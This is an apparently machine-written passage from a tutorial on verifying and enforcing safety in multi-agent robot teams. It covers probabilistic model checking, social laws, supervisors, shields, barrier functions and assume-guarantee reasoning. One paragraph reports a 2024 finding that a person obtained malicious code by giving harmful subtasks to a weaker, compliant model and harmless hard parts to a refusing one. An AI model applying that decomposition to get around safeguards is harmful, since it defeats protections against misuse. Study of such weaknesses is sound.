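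PRISM-games, an extension of the model checker PRISM, can also calculate the best threshold. In its logic, which *Symbolic Verification and Strategy Synthesis for Turn-based Stochastic Games* (2022) sets out, the query

⟨⟨A⟩⟩Pmax=?[F p]

asks for the highest probability of reaching p that team A can guarantee. When players take turns, the calculation works backwards from the goal, which has value 1. The value of a move is the average of the values of the states it may lead to, weighted by their probabilities. The team picks the move with the highest value, and outsiders pick the one with the lowest.

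Suppose that a failed action ends the rescue. Once the corridor is swept, only carrying remains, so the value is 0.90. Before the sweep it is 0.98 × 0.90 = 0.882, before the lift 0.794, and at the start

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.98 × 0.90 ≈ 0.754

Each action works at least nine times in ten, but the team fails about one time in four.

*Multi-player Equilibria Verification for Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2020) explains that PRISM-games also handles games in which players choose at the same time, without knowing one another's moves. If the two-corridor game is played this way, Carrier's value is 0.5. Carrier can guarantee 0.5 by tossing a coin to choose a corridor, and the digger can prevent it from getting more by blocking a corridor at random.

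The result also depends on what happens after a failure. If a failed action changes nothing and the robot can try again without limit, the probability that the person eventually gets out is 1, even if the gripper works only one time in a hundred. A step limit gives a more useful number. If each attempt takes one step, the probability of success within four steps is 0.754. Within five steps, the plan can absorb one failure of any action, and the probability is

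0.754 × (1 + 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.02 + 0.10) ≈ 0.958

One spare step helps a great deal if the robots can try again, but not if Lifter's first failure breaks its arm. The model therefore needs a separate fact for permanent damage.

According to *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making* (2022), PRISM-games builds the complete game before checking it, so every battery level and clock reading adds to the work. Alechina and Logan note that PRISM's treatment of resources assumes that costs only grow over time. If the robots can recharge a battery, its charge level should therefore be modelled as part of the state.

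### Agents that fail together

Lifting is one of the two weakest steps, so someone might send a second lifter that tries if the first one fails. If their failures are independent, both fail one time in a hundred, and the plan's success rate rises to

0.95 × 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.90 ≈ 0.830

If the second lifter fails whenever the first does, the rate stays at 0.754. Most pairs will be somewhere in between. Let c be the probability that the second lifter fails on a load after the first has failed on it. The success rate of the plan is then

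0.838 × (1 − 0.10c)

where 0.838 is the product of the other three rates. With c = 0.5, this gives 0.796, so the second lifter provides a little over half the benefit that the independent calculation promises.

The load itself can cause both failures, for example if it is too heavy for either arm. Lifters trained on the same data may also share its gaps. If the data contained no wet concrete, both may misjudge their grip on the same wet slab. The risk seems at least as great for software agents built on one language model. They run the same network, so a sentence that misleads one is likely to mislead the other, even if their instructions give them different roles. Random variation in their answers helps only with random mistakes. Building one agent on another developer's model may help more, but that model may have learned from much of the same text.

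Measuring c requires both lifters to attempt the same loads, because separate tests don't show how often they fail together. If each fails on 20 of 200 loads, independent failures would coincide on about two. If they coincide on twelve, c is about 0.6 and the plan's success rate is about 0.788. In the game model, the verifier can represent a shared cause as a fact, such as *too heavy*, that is set randomly once at the start and affects both robots. Modelling the failures as two separate random slips would make them independent again.

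### Where the rates come from

The rates can come from trials or records of earlier missions. Kurpiewski and colleagues build their model of a research rocket from flight data such as speed, pitch angle and GPS position, and include variation in the weather. These data describe the conditions in which the rocket has flown, so the rates may not hold in stronger wind. In the rescue, Carrier's rate should come from trials in the dust and broken concrete that lifting and sweeping leave behind, because a rate from a clean yard would probably be too high.

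Every measured rate is uncertain, and the errors combine. If a lifter succeeds in 90 trials out of 100, a 95 per cent confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 0.83 to 0.94. For a plan whose steps must all work, the relative standard error of the product is approximately

√( Σ (1 − pᵢ) / (nᵢpᵢ) )

where pᵢ is the measured rate of step i and nᵢ the number of trials. With 100 trials of each action, this is about 5.4 per cent, which puts the plan's success rate between roughly 0.67 and 0.83. The formula assumes that the four estimates are independent.

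A more cautious method lets an opponent choose each rate from its interval. For this plan, the opponent would choose the lowest rates, whose product is about 0.56, though it is unlikely that all four rates are that low at once. In a larger game, the lowest rate isn't always the worst for the team, because an action that works more often may also block a corridor more often. The checker therefore has to search for the worst combination.

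If the mission requires a success rate of at least 0.70, the range from 0.67 to 0.83 is too wide to establish whether the team meets it. Four hundred trials of each action with the same results would narrow the range to between 0.71 and 0.79, all of which is above 0.70.

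## Safety constraints on the group and on each member

A plan can keep each robot within its own limits and still overload something they share. Suppose the way out crosses a damaged floor that can bear 200 kg. Lifter weighs 120 kg and Carrier 110 kg, so either can cross alone, but together they weigh 230 kg and would exceed the limit. A rule such as "Stay out of the room with the gas leak" applies to each robot separately, because each can keep or break it alone. Fawcett and Konidaris write this sort of rule with their every-agent operator.

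If each of the three robots has a strategy that keeps it out of the gas room whatever the others do, all three can follow their strategies at once, and none of them will enter. Many other requirements don't carry over from the members to the group in this way.

| Requirement | Members and group |
|---|---|
| No robot enters the gas room | The group keeps it if every member does |
| The load on the floor is at most 200 kg | Each member can keep it alone while the group breaks it |
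| Every robot can get through the doorway | Each can do so alone, but two that arrive together may block each other |
| Some robot is always watching the exit | The group can keep it by taking turns, even if no member watches all the time |

AI models that are safe individually can also be harmful in combination. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt reported in 2024 that a person could obtain malicious code by giving the difficult but harmless parts of the job to a capable model that refuses harmful requests, and the easy but harmful parts to a weaker model that doesn't.

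### When a group limit splits into member rules

Dai, Benini and colleagues (2017), in *Learning-based Formal Synthesis of Cooperative Multi-agent Systems*, use an exact test for whether a group requirement can be split. They treat the requirement as a set L of allowed sequences of events. Pᵢ(L) is what remains of those sequences when everything except agent i's own events is deleted, and Pᵢ⁻¹ turns this back into the set of all team sequences that would look that way to agent i. The requirement is separable, meaning that it splits into one rule per agent with nothing lost or added, exactly when

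L = P₁⁻¹(P₁(L)) ∩ … ∩ Pₙ⁻¹(Pₙ(L))

The floor limit fails this test. The sequence "Lifter enters, Lifter leaves, Carrier enters" is allowed. Lifter's part is "enter, leave" and Carrier's part is "enter". The sequence "Lifter enters, Carrier enters, Lifter leaves" has the same parts, but it overloads the floor. No pair of rules, each about one robot's own movements, can allow the first sequence and forbid the second.

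A designer can still choose stricter rules that split into one for each robot. The rules could give each robot a fixed share of the 200 kg, but Lifter needs 120 kg and Carrier needs 110 kg, so whichever robot gets enough to cross, the other never can. The rules could instead use a clock. If crossing takes 40 seconds, Lifter could enter only in the first 15 seconds of even minutes and Carrier only in the first 15 seconds of odd ones. Each crossing then ends by the 55th second, which leaves five seconds for differences between the clocks.

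### Checking safety and success together

Suppose that the person has to leave on a stretcher, that carrying it takes both Lifter and Carrier, and that both must be on the floor at once to get it across. Let *overload* be the fact that the load on the floor exceeds 200 kg. The formulas

⟨⟨team⟩⟩G ¬overload

⟨⟨team⟩⟩F out

are both true. The team can stay safe for ever by never crossing, and it can reach the exit by crossing together. (The model records the overload but doesn't make the floor collapse, since the official limit probably includes a margin.) The formula that matters is

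⟨⟨team⟩⟩(G ¬overload ∧ F out)

and it is false, because every run that reaches the exit breaks the limit on the way. A verifier who checked safety and success separately would approve a team that can't do its job safely.

The combined formula belongs to ATL\*, which takes more computation to check than ATL. When every agent sees the whole state, the verifier can use an equivalent ATL formula:

⟨⟨team⟩⟩(¬overload U (out ∧ ⟨⟨team⟩⟩G ¬overload))

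The checker first finds the states from which the team can stay safe for ever. It then works backwards from those where the person is also outside, adding only safe states. The shorter formula ⟨⟨team⟩⟩(¬overload U out) is too weak because it permits an overload in the step when the person gets out or at any time afterwards.

If the combined check fails, the team needs a different action rather than more caution. For example, Carrier could cross alone and pull the stretcher over on a rope while Lifter waits on the near side. The modeller would have to add the rope to the capability table and include the weight of the person and the stretcher in the load.

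The same check has to follow every attempt to enforce a limit, because each method below makes a team safer by removing options and can remove the only ones that lead to the exit.

### Permits and locks

The simplest way to enforce the floor limit is a lock. A robot requests a permit before it enters and returns it after it leaves. If a lock for weight has 200 units and Lifter takes 120, Carrier has to wait, but a 40 kg Scout could still enter. The lock keeps the load within the limit as long as every robot requests a permit first and declares its true weight. The lock tracks only which permits are out, so the robots can keep their plans private.

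Locks can prevent the team from reaching its goal when a task needs two of them. If Lifter holds the floor and waits for the doorway, while Carrier holds the doorway and waits for the floor, neither will ever move. Requiring every robot to take the locks in the same order prevents this. A robot that breaks down on the floor is harder to deal with, because it never returns its permit. If Lifter's permit expires after five minutes, Carrier may enter while Lifter is still there. The lock should therefore release a permit only on evidence that the robot has left, even if some permits are never released as a result.

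An example in *A Truthful Multiunit Profit-Optimal Mechanism for Synthesizing Social Laws* (2026) shows how to state such requirements in ATL. Two agents each fill a small cache and must then move the data to shared storage, which only one may use at a time. One of the requirements is

⟨⟨ ⟩⟩G(priority₁ → ⟨⟨1⟩⟩X control₁)

The empty brackets mean "on every run", so whenever agent 1 has priority, it can take control of the storage in the next step. Another requirement lets an agent that has control keep it. This is useful for a long transfer, but an agent that keeps control forever prevents the other from ever getting it. A verifier should also check that each agent eventually gets control.

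### Social laws

A social law is a set of restrictions that a designer fixes in advance for all agents. *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) gives the example of robots that keep to the right of a path. If all of them do so, they avoid head-on collisions without a central controller or negotiation. Each programmer gives up some plans and in return can rely on how the other robots will behave.

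Their first traffic law is for robots on a square grid that can't sense one another. Every robot must keep moving around a single loop that passes through every cell. All robots advance one cell per step, so the distances between them along the loop never change and they can't collide. Unlike a ban on all movement, the law also lets every robot reach every destination. But on a 10 × 10 grid, a robot whose destination is the cell just behind it has to travel 99 steps.

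Shoham and Tennenholtz's second law improves on their first but needs robots with better sensors, able to see one cell away. It lays a coarser grid of one-way lanes over the original one, and at junctions the robot that arrives first goes first. If two arrive together, the one travelling along a column has priority. They warn that simpler rules, such as giving way to robots from the right, quickly lead to deadlock, because four robots that reach a crossroads from four directions would all wait for one another.

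Tie-breaking rules matter on the damaged floor too. Under the law "don't enter while another robot is on the floor", Lifter and Carrier might both see an empty floor and enter in the same step. Adding "Carrier waits if Lifter is at the edge" prevents this, as long as Carrier can see the edge.

Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that finding a good law automatically is NP-complete in their general model, so no known method does it in polynomial time. When several laws would work, Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (*Minimal Social Laws*, 1998) prefer one that imposes as few constraints as possible while keeping the agents' goals reachable. This gives agents the most freedom to adapt when their abilities or goals change.

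*Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments* (Fernandez, Probine and colleagues, 2026) extends social laws to actions with uncertain results. In its smallest example, two agents stand at opposite corners of a 2 × 2 grid and want to swap places. Each receives a reward of 1 for arriving and nothing if they collide. Without a law, neither agent can guarantee itself a reward above 0. Under a law that allows only clockwise moves, both arrive.

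Their measure of a law starts from Eᵢ, the reward agent i could expect under the law if it planned as though the others did nothing. A law is α-robust if every agent receives at least α · Eᵢ when all of them obey the law and plan this way. A strict speed limit may have a high α but a low Eᵢ. If α = 0.95 and Eᵢ = 6, the agent can count on 5.7, whereas a looser law with α = 0.8 and Eᵢ = 10 gives it 8.

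The looser law may not be safe enough. If a collision ends all reward, an α of 0.9 still allows a collision in one run out of ten. A law that must protect people or the floor therefore needs a separate safety check, however good its average result.

### Supervisors that disable actions

A supervisor is an automaton that tracks what the robots do and disables certain actions. Dai and colleagues divide events into controllable ones, which the supervisor can prevent, and uncontrollable ones, which it can't. A supervisor can exactly enforce a requirement only if no uncontrollable event turns an allowed sequence of events into a forbidden one.

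The floor limit passes this test if a central supervisor can disable both robots' "enter" actions, because it can disable each robot's action while the other is on the floor. If the supervisor controls only Carrier, the floor limit fails, because Lifter's entry is uncontrollable and can happen whenever Carrier is on the floor.

In that case, the standard method keeps the largest part of the requirement that the supervisor can enforce. If Lifter may return to the floor at any time, that part forbids Carrier from ever entering. This keeps the floor safe but may make the rescue impossible. If Lifter crosses only once and the supervisor knows this, Carrier can enter after Lifter has left.

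A supervisor must also keep the team out of states from which an uncontrollable event could break a constraint. If Carrier is on a slope above the floor and could slide onto it, the supervisor cannot prevent the slide, so it must keep Lifter off the floor while Carrier is on the slope. The supervisor needs a model that includes such slides and sensors that report every event it depends on. Before a supervisor is used, the verifier should check that the supervised team can still reach the exit from every state it might enter.

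### Shields for learning agents

A learning agent improves by trying actions and receiving rewards, so its behaviour changes and nobody can fully specify it in advance. It can earn good rewards and still act unsafely. In a test with a single learner, *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that an agent without a shield came to earn a reasonable reward but kept breaking the safety rule throughout training. A shield prevents this by removing unsafe actions before the agent chooses, or by replacing an unsafe choice afterwards. Monitors do a similar job for language-model agents as they run.

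A central shield for a team can remove exactly the unsafe combinations of actions, but it needs each agent's intended action in advance. If each agent chooses alone, it needs its own list of permitted actions, called a mask, and every combination of actions that the agents' masks allow must be safe.

Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, explain the difficulty with an example that has the same structure as the damaged floor. Two agents each choose 0 or 1, and only the pair (1, 1) is unsafe. In the floor example, 1 means being on the floor. If each mask must be safe whatever the other agent does, both agents can choose only 0, and neither ever crosses. If agent 2 promises to choose 0, agent 1's mask can contain both actions.

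Adalat and colleagues build masks from such promises, one temporal formula for each agent. A computer accepts a set of promises if it passes two tests:

1. The promises together imply the group's safety rule.
2. The starting state belongs to a set of states in which every agent has at least one permitted action, every promise is still intact, and every combination of permitted actions leads back into the set.

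The second test works much like the earlier algorithm for "always". Accepting all the promises at once lets each agent rely on the others' promises without a circular argument. The agents don't need to communicate while they act, but each must be able to work out its own mask from what it observes.

In one test environment, two agents hold doors open by standing on pressure plates while a third runs through. The safety rule requires the runner to always have a way back until it reaches the goal. Without promises from the door holders, the runner's mask keeps it safe by never letting it enter the doorways. If both holders promise to stay on their plates until the runner reaches the goal, the runner's mask can let it through.

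The usual method of deriving independent masks from the safety rule failed in three of the six environments. For the doors, Adalat and colleagues instead gave the runner the stricter rule of staying out. The other two, a warehouse and a route-laying game, had no independent masks for comparison. Where such masks were available, agents with promises earned more reward than agents with masks, and came close to the results of a central shield. The search for suitable promises accepted 390 of 4,097 candidate sets in a food-gathering game, but only 22 of 12,001 for a line of cars. Not counting the search, training took about as long as with independent masks. Adalat and colleagues ran each setting three times. The standard versions of these environments have only two or three learning agents, so the results don't show how the method would work for a large team.

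### How much a shield can cost

Partial information makes masks stricter. In Yang and Yoshida (2026), *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, each robot's shield tracks the situations that fit what the robot has observed and looks for actions permitted in all of them. Yang and Yoshida compared a cautious shield with a more permissive one on small grids, where robots that couldn't communicate chose at random among the permitted moves. The table gives some of their results for 4 × 4 grids with nine obstacles and seven free cells.

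| Robots | Sight, in cells | Shield | Collision | No safe action offered | All reached their targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | – | none | 72.7% | 0% | 27.3% |
| 2 | 2 | cautious | 0% | 0% | 5.1% |
| 2 | 2 | permissive | 0% | 0% | 92.9% |
| 2 | 0 | permissive | 0% | 32.5% | 29.5% |
| 3 | – | none | 96.9% | 0% | 3.1% |
| 3 | 1 | permissive | 0% | 41.4% | 25.6% |
| 3 | 2 | permissive | 0% | 2.2% | 53.3% |

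Both shields prevented every collision, so a safety test alone wouldn't distinguish them. But two robots that saw two cells away reached their targets about eighteen times as often under the permissive shield as under the cautious one, which mostly made them stand still. On a 3 × 3 grid, even robots that had learned to reach their targets did only slightly better under the cautious shield than robots moving at random.

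The permissive shield depended heavily on how far the robots could see. With three robots, it had no safe action to offer in 41.4 per cent of runs when they could see one cell, and in 2.2 per cent when they could see two. A designer still has to decide what a robot should do when this happens. Stopping isn't safe if another robot is about to enter the same cell.

Yang and Yoshida count a collision only when two robots end a step in the same cell, so the zeros in the table don't rule out collisions between neighbouring robots that swap places.

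### Barrier functions for moving robots

Masks suit agents that choose from a short list of actions. A moving robot can choose any speed or acceleration within a range, and a barrier function limits that choice. It is a function h of the robots' positions and speeds that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The controller keeps

dh/dt + γh ≥ 0

where γ is a positive number. When h is large, it may fall quickly. As h approaches zero it has to fall more and more slowly, and at zero it can't fall at all, so a robot that starts in a safe state stays in one. If h is the distance to the floor and the controller can set the speed directly, the rule limits the approach speed to γh. With γ = 1.3 per second, this is 2.6 metres per second at a distance of two metres and 0.65 at half a metre.

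*A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou, 2026) applies this to robots whose corridors cross. At most one robot may be in the crossing at a time, and the same limit applies to Lifter and Carrier on the floor. Each robot has its own h, which is negative when the robot is closer to the crossing than its stopping distance plus a margin. For two robots, the group's function is roughly the larger of their two values, because the pair is safe as long as at least one of them is outside. For more robots, it is roughly the smallest of these pairwise values.

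A central computer collects every robot's position and speed. At each moment, it looks for accelerations close to what the robots would choose for themselves, while respecting the barrier and the rules on who should give way. Brakes have limits, so it can't always satisfy the barrier condition exactly. Rostomyan and colleagues therefore allow violations of up to some bound δ and enlarge the margin to compensate. To guarantee a margin of d, the controller has to work with a margin d₀ such that

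d₀² ≥ d² + δ/γ

For example, if d is 3 metres, γ is 1.3 and δ is 9.1, then d₀ has to be at least 4 metres.

Two robots at a crossing can each stop to let the other pass and then wait forever. Rostomyan and colleagues prevent this by setting how strongly each robot in a pair should yield to the other. They prove that if every robot's own controller would start it moving from rest, and one robot has priority over all the others, the robots can't all stop permanently before the first one gets through. Their definition of deadlock no longer applies once one robot has cleared the crossing, so with three or more robots, a verifier should also check that the rest get through.

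In simulations with two robots, no collision occurred, and reversing the priority reversed the order in which they crossed. Each calculation took 1.4 milliseconds on average. When the robot with priority braked to a halt 10 metres before the centre of the crossing, the other went first instead of waiting. Rostomyan and colleagues also state that if a robot fails inside the crossing, the other stops at the edge, so the pair stays safe but the second robot doesn't get through. Their proofs assume that all robots follow the computer's commands, so the evidence for these failure cases comes from simulation.

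### If one member fails or breaks the rules

The methods above deal differently with a robot that stops, which does nothing from then on, and one that defects, which may do anything it can.

| Method | If one robot stops | If one robot ignores the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Lock | The limit holds, but the others may wait for ever | The limit can fail unless the lock controls a physical gate |
| Continuous loop on a grid | The next robot runs into it | Robots can collide |
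| Supervisor | The limit holds if standing still is safe in every state | The robot's actions become uncontrollable, so the old guarantee lapses |
| Masks based on promises | The limit holds if every promise can be kept by standing still | The other masks may rely on a broken promise |
| Barrier function | The others can stay out if they have room to brake | It may enter while another robot is inside |

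To test what happens when a robot stops, the modeller adds an outside player that can switch off one robot at any moment. The state must then record which robot is off, if any, which makes the model for a team of three at most four times as large. The verifier can check separately whether the team stays safe and whether it still reaches the goal. A team with only as many robots as the goal requires cannot reach it if one is switched off at the start.

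Defection requires more care. It seems enough to check, for each robot i, that the rest of the team can ensure safety without it:

⟨⟨team without i⟩⟩G ¬overload

If Carrier or Lifter defects, the other can keep the load within the limit by staying off the floor. Both checks pass, but each assumes that the loyal robot knows from the start which teammate will defect. In the actual plan, Lifter crosses while Carrier waits at the edge. If Carrier then drives onto the floor, Lifter can't get off in time.

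The team needs one joint strategy that stays safe whichever robot departs from it. ATL can't express this requirement, but Strategy Logic can. For the floor, the strategy depends on where Carrier waits. Suppose Lifter needs five seconds to notice Carrier approaching and 40 seconds to leave the floor. Carrier must then wait more than 45 seconds' drive away, or 22.5 metres at a top speed of half a metre per second. The opposite case is easier because Carrier can stay off the floor if Lifter refuses to leave.

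Fernandez and colleagues describe a more general measure from research on social norms. A system of rules is k-robust if it still works when up to k agents don't comply. With ten robots and k = 2, there are 45 possible pairs of defectors. For a safety limit, testing these pairs also covers single defectors, because a defector is free to do anything, including follow the rules.

How many defectors to allow for depends partly on who built the robots. Tennenholtz (1998) points out in *Stable Social Laws* that research on social laws had assumed obedience, although agents from different designers may find some laws irrational to follow. If Carrier's owner earns money for each rescue and loses time by waiting at the floor, Carrier may have a reason to cross early. The designer can change the rewards so that Carrier does better by waiting, or install a gate that weighs each robot before letting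 it through. If the gate is the only way onto the floor, it enforces the limit whatever the robots' programs do, but it is another part that can fail. If it jams shut, the floor is safe but nobody gets out, so the joint check of safety and success has to include the gate.

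## Dividing the check among the agents

Ten agents with ten states each can have 10¹⁰ combined states, and every further agent multiplies that number by ten. This growth, known as the state explosion, limits any check that builds a model of the whole team. Seven such agents can have ten million states, more than the counting game that ATL\*AS solved. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2013) say in *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* that checkers that store sets of states compactly can handle around 10¹⁵ states and beyond, or about fifteen such agents.

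Robots that move continuously are even harder to verify. In one set of tests in *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (2022), the checker verified systems of one and two robots almost instantly, but it couldn't verify a system of three within the 60-second limit.

The methods below avoid building the whole model. They work best where planning is also easiest, in teams whose members rarely affect one another.

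### Checking one robot at a time

In assume-guarantee reasoning, a verifier checks each agent against a short description of its surroundings instead of against the other agents' full models. Dai and colleagues write the result of such a check as

⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩

which means that any system that contains agent M and satisfies the assumption A also satisfies the property P. This is an assume-guarantee contract: M promises P, provided that its surroundings behave as A describes. All three are automata, and P has an extra error state, which it enters as soon as a sequence of events breaks the property. The checker runs the three together, and the contract holds exactly when they can't reach the error state. If M has ten states and A and P have three each, there are at most 90 combinations to search.

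Dennis and colleagues used this approach for their searching and lifting robots. They checked each robot's program alone, with perceptions and messages arriving at random, so the results hold whatever the robot sees or hears. They proved one statement about each robot:

- Whenever the searching robot believes it has found the person, it eventually believes it has sent the position to the lifting robot.
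- Whenever the lifting robot has received such a message, it eventually believes that the person is free.

Neither statement says anything about the radio, so they added the assumption that every message the searching robot sends arrives. This gives a chain:

found → sent → received → free

Each arrow means "always eventually leads to", so the searching robot's belief always eventually leads to the lifting robot's belief. Dennis and colleagues derived this last step by logic alone, without exploring the two programs together.

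The weakest part of this proof is that the lifting robot concludes that the person is free because it has moved some rubble. In a more careful version, the robot keeps lifting until its sensors report that the area is clear. That may never happen, so the statement about the lifting robot no longer holds. Dennis and colleagues could still prove that once the robot believes a person is at some position, it eventually either intends to free them or believes they are free. To get back to the original conclusion, they had to assume that whenever the robot intends to free the person, it eventually believes the rubble is gone. This assumes away most of the physical difficulty of the rescue, so the proof shows that the robot makes the right decisions without showing that it is strong enough to lift the rubble.

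### When promises depend on each other

The chain works because each link depends only on earlier ones. Suppose instead that Lifter and Carrier have to lift a beam together, and that each sends "ready" only after it has received "ready" from the other. Both contracts hold:

⟨Carrier is eventually ready⟩ Lifter ⟨Lifter is eventually ready⟩

⟨Lifter is eventually ready⟩ Carrier ⟨Carrier is eventually ready⟩

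Neither robot ever sends anything, yet both contracts hold, because a robot satisfies its contract whenever the contract's assumption is false. The contracts therefore don't guarantee that both robots will be ready.

The rule that Dai and colleagues use has a closing condition that catches this mistake. To prove P for a team M₁, …, Mₙ, the verifier must show that

- ⟨Aᵢ⟩ Mᵢ ⟨P⟩ holds for every agent i
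- every sequence of events that violates all the assumptions A₁, …, Aₙ still satisfies P.

To see why this is enough, suppose some run of the team violated P. By the closing condition, the run would satisfy at least one assumption, say Aᵢ. But then, by agent i's contract, the run would satisfy P, which is a contradiction. Dai and colleagues state the rule for finite sequences, but the same argument works for endless runs.

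In the beam example, P is "both robots are eventually ready". The run in which neither robot sends anything violates both assumptions and P, so the closing condition fails and the rule does not prove P.

Checking this condition takes extra work, because the checker has to combine all the assumptions. Ten assumptions with three states each have up to 59,049 combinations, which is manageable, but with ten states each they have as many as the ten agents themselves. The method therefore saves work only if the assumptions are much simpler than the agents.

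The simplest way to repair the beam example is to have Lifter go first and send "ready" as soon as it is in place. A weaker condition is enough for safety promises, which can depend on each other in both directions as long as each holds at the start and, at every later step, depends only on what the other agents did before. No promise can then be the first to fail, because a robot may break its promise only after another has broken one. This argument doesn't work for "eventually" promises, because a robot can put off an action forever without there being a first moment at which it has failed. The promise-based masks in the previous section rely on similar reasoning.

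Circular waiting can be hard to spot. *Assume-Guarantee Verification of Strategic Ability* (Mikulski, Jamroga and Kurpiewski, 2023) extends assume-guarantee reasoning to what a team can ensure when its members have limited information. In the paper's example, two trains share a tunnel. A light shows the number of the train that may go through and turns red once that train has left. Under the paper's strategy, each train returns to the entrance only while the light shows the other train's number, so the trains take turns forever.

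But suppose train 2 leaves the tunnel and the light turns red before train 1 returns. Both trains are now away. Each is waiting for the other's number, which can appear only when the other train is at the entrance, so nothing moves again. Read literally, the definition of success does not cover this run, because it applies only to endless runs and this one stops.

### Splitting a team goal into local goals

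To check the agents separately, the verifier needs a local goal for each one. Together, the local goals must imply the team's goal, but they don't have to be equivalent to it.

Some goals, like the limit on the damaged floor, can't be split exactly. Neither can "Lifter lifts before Carrier enters the corridor", because Lifter's part is *lift* and Carrier's part is *enter* in both the allowed sequence *lift*, *enter* and the forbidden sequence *enter*, *lift*. This goal does split if Carrier can observe the lift or receives a message about it. *Lift* is then one of Carrier's events too, and Carrier's local goal becomes "enter only after the lift". A goal that won't split is therefore a reason to check whether the design lacks a message.

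In Partovi and Lin's *Assume-guarantee Cooperative Satisfaction of Multi-agent Systems*, every robot receives the whole goal instead of a part assigned in advance. It works out which parts it can satisfy alone and what it needs from the others, so if one robot fails, another may already cover its part. In their model, a fact holds for the team if it holds for at least one robot. A robot that makes a fact true therefore needs nothing from the others, but a robot that needs a fact to be false depends on all of them to keep it false.

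The team can achieve the goal if the parts that the robots satisfy imply it when combined, and if each robot's assumption is true of the others unconditionally, which prevents circular reasoning. However, the robots' goals require only that a suitable run exists, and different parts may be true on different runs. For example, Scout has one trip left and can use it to visit the cellar or the attic, but not both.

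Mikulski and colleagues give two schemes for verifying a team's ability by checking one agent's strategy at a time. Both are sound, so a successful check means the team has the ability. The simpler scheme can miss abilities that the team has, but the more complex one is also complete. For agents that remember everything, checking one agent takes at most exponential time, even though the question for the whole team is undecidable. These results are consistent because someone must still find suitable assumptions, and no algorithm can settle every case. *STV+AGR* (2022), which describes a tool for this kind of check, calls defining the right assumptions the main difficulty.

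### Learning the missing assumptions

Dai and colleagues generate the assumptions automatically with a modified version of L\*, an algorithm that learns an automaton through queries about it. They seek the weakest assumption, which forbids only behaviour that would make the agent violate the property.

Suppose that Carrier enters the corridor when Lifter sends "done", and that no rubble may fall while Carrier is inside. The usual method of learning assumptions would proceed as follows:

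1. The learner asks whether particular sequences of Lifter's events are harmless to Carrier. The sequence *lift*, *done* is harmless, but *done*, *lift* isn't.
2. From the answers, it proposes an automaton, which here might mean "no lifting after *done*".
3. The checker tests whether Carrier is safe under this assumption. If not, it returns a harmful sequence that the assumption still allows, and the learner revises its proposal.
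4. The checker tests whether Lifter satisfies the assumption. If not, it returns a sequence that Lifter can produce and the assumption forbids.
5. If that sequence is harmless to Carrier, the assumption was too strict and the learner revises it. Otherwise, the checker has found a real fault in the team.

If Lifter still follows the rule "lift whenever *found* holds", the checker finds the sequence *lift*, *done*, *lift*. The assumption is correct, and the error is in Lifter's program.

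L\* needs at most as many proposals as the smallest automaton for its target has states. But in the worst case, that automaton is larger than the model of the agent it protects, so learning it saves no work.

Dai and colleagues also use learning to construct a local supervisor for each robot, even without a prior model of the robot. The supervisor is only as reliable as the answers to the learner's queries. If those answers come from trials, a behaviour that never occurred in a trial won't appear in the result.

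### Splitting the goal and the team together

For goals in Capability Temporal Logic, Leahy and colleagues divide the formula and the team at the same time. An SMT solver chooses one option wherever the goal offers alternatives, and assigns agents so that every remaining task has enough agents with each required capability. It also tries to give different parts of the formula to separate subteams, giving the most weight to splits near the top of the formula.

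The temporal operators are harder to divide, because separate subteams can't choose a common moment. Suppose that one robot has to light the stairwell until, at some moment between minutes 10 and 20, another starts lifting in the cellar and a third starts filming in the attic:

light U[10,20) (lift ∧ film)

The method replaces this with the stricter goal

G[0,20) light ∧ G[10,20) lift ∧ G[10,20) film

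The stricter goal requires the light to stay on for the full 20 minutes, and lifting and filming to continue throughout the last ten. Three subteams can each plan for one part without consulting the others, and any plan that satisfies this goal also satisfies the original. But some plans satisfy only the original. A lifting robot with three minutes of charge might be enough for the original goal, but it can't lift for ten minutes.

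In an example with ten agents, the method drops one of two alternative tasks and splits the rest of the goal among subteams of three, one, two and two agents, leaving two agents unused. Splitting is safe because this logic sets only minimum numbers, so the presence of robots from another subteam can't break a requirement. The whole team could exceed an upper limit, like the one on the damaged floor, even if every subteam kept to it.

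Leahy and colleagues compared the method with planning for the whole team at once on a 25-cell grid. They ran 100 trials for each team size and stopped any run that reached 120 seconds. The table gives averages, including the slack (the number of agents the team can spare).

| Agents | First plan, undivided | First plan, split | Best plan, undivided | Best plan, split | Slack, undivided | Slack, split |
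|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.60 s | 0.96 s | 7.81 s | 1.02 s | 0.88 | 0 |
| 20 | 3.51 s | 3.38 s | 120 s | 5.42 s | 0.79 | 0 |
| 30 | 5.30 s | 2.56 s | 120 s | 22.58 s | 0.87 | 0.01 |
| 40 | 6.56 s | 7.43 s | 120 s | 120 s | 0.89 | 0 |
| 50 | 20.65 s | 11.78 s | 120 s | 120 s | 0.88 | 0.33 |

Splitting the check makes finding any workable plan at most about twice as fast, and with 40 agents it was slower on average. Finding any workable plan is enough to show that one exists. Splitting helps much more when the goal is to find the plan with the most slack. With 20 agents it was at least 22 times as fast, and the exact figure is unknown because every undivided run reached the time limit. But the solver doesn't consider slack when it assigns agents, so the split plans had almost none, and losing a single agent could make the mission fail.

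It also ignores where the agents start and how long they take to travel, so it may choose a split that no subteam can carry out on time. Leahy and colleagues leave for future work a way to report such failures to the solver so that it can try a different split. The method dates from 2020, so the times in the table would probably be different with current solvers and computers. Research on assigning tasks to mixed robot teams, such as *Min-Max Regret Task Allocation and Planning of Heterogeneous Multi-Robot System* (2026), still cites the method.

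### Any number of identical robots

A swarm may contain hundreds of copies of one robot, and its exact size may be unknown in advance. Checking every possible size is impossible, but checking one small team is sometimes enough. A cutoff is a team size beyond which additional agents add no behaviour that matters to the property being checked. If the property holds at the cutoff, it holds for every larger team.

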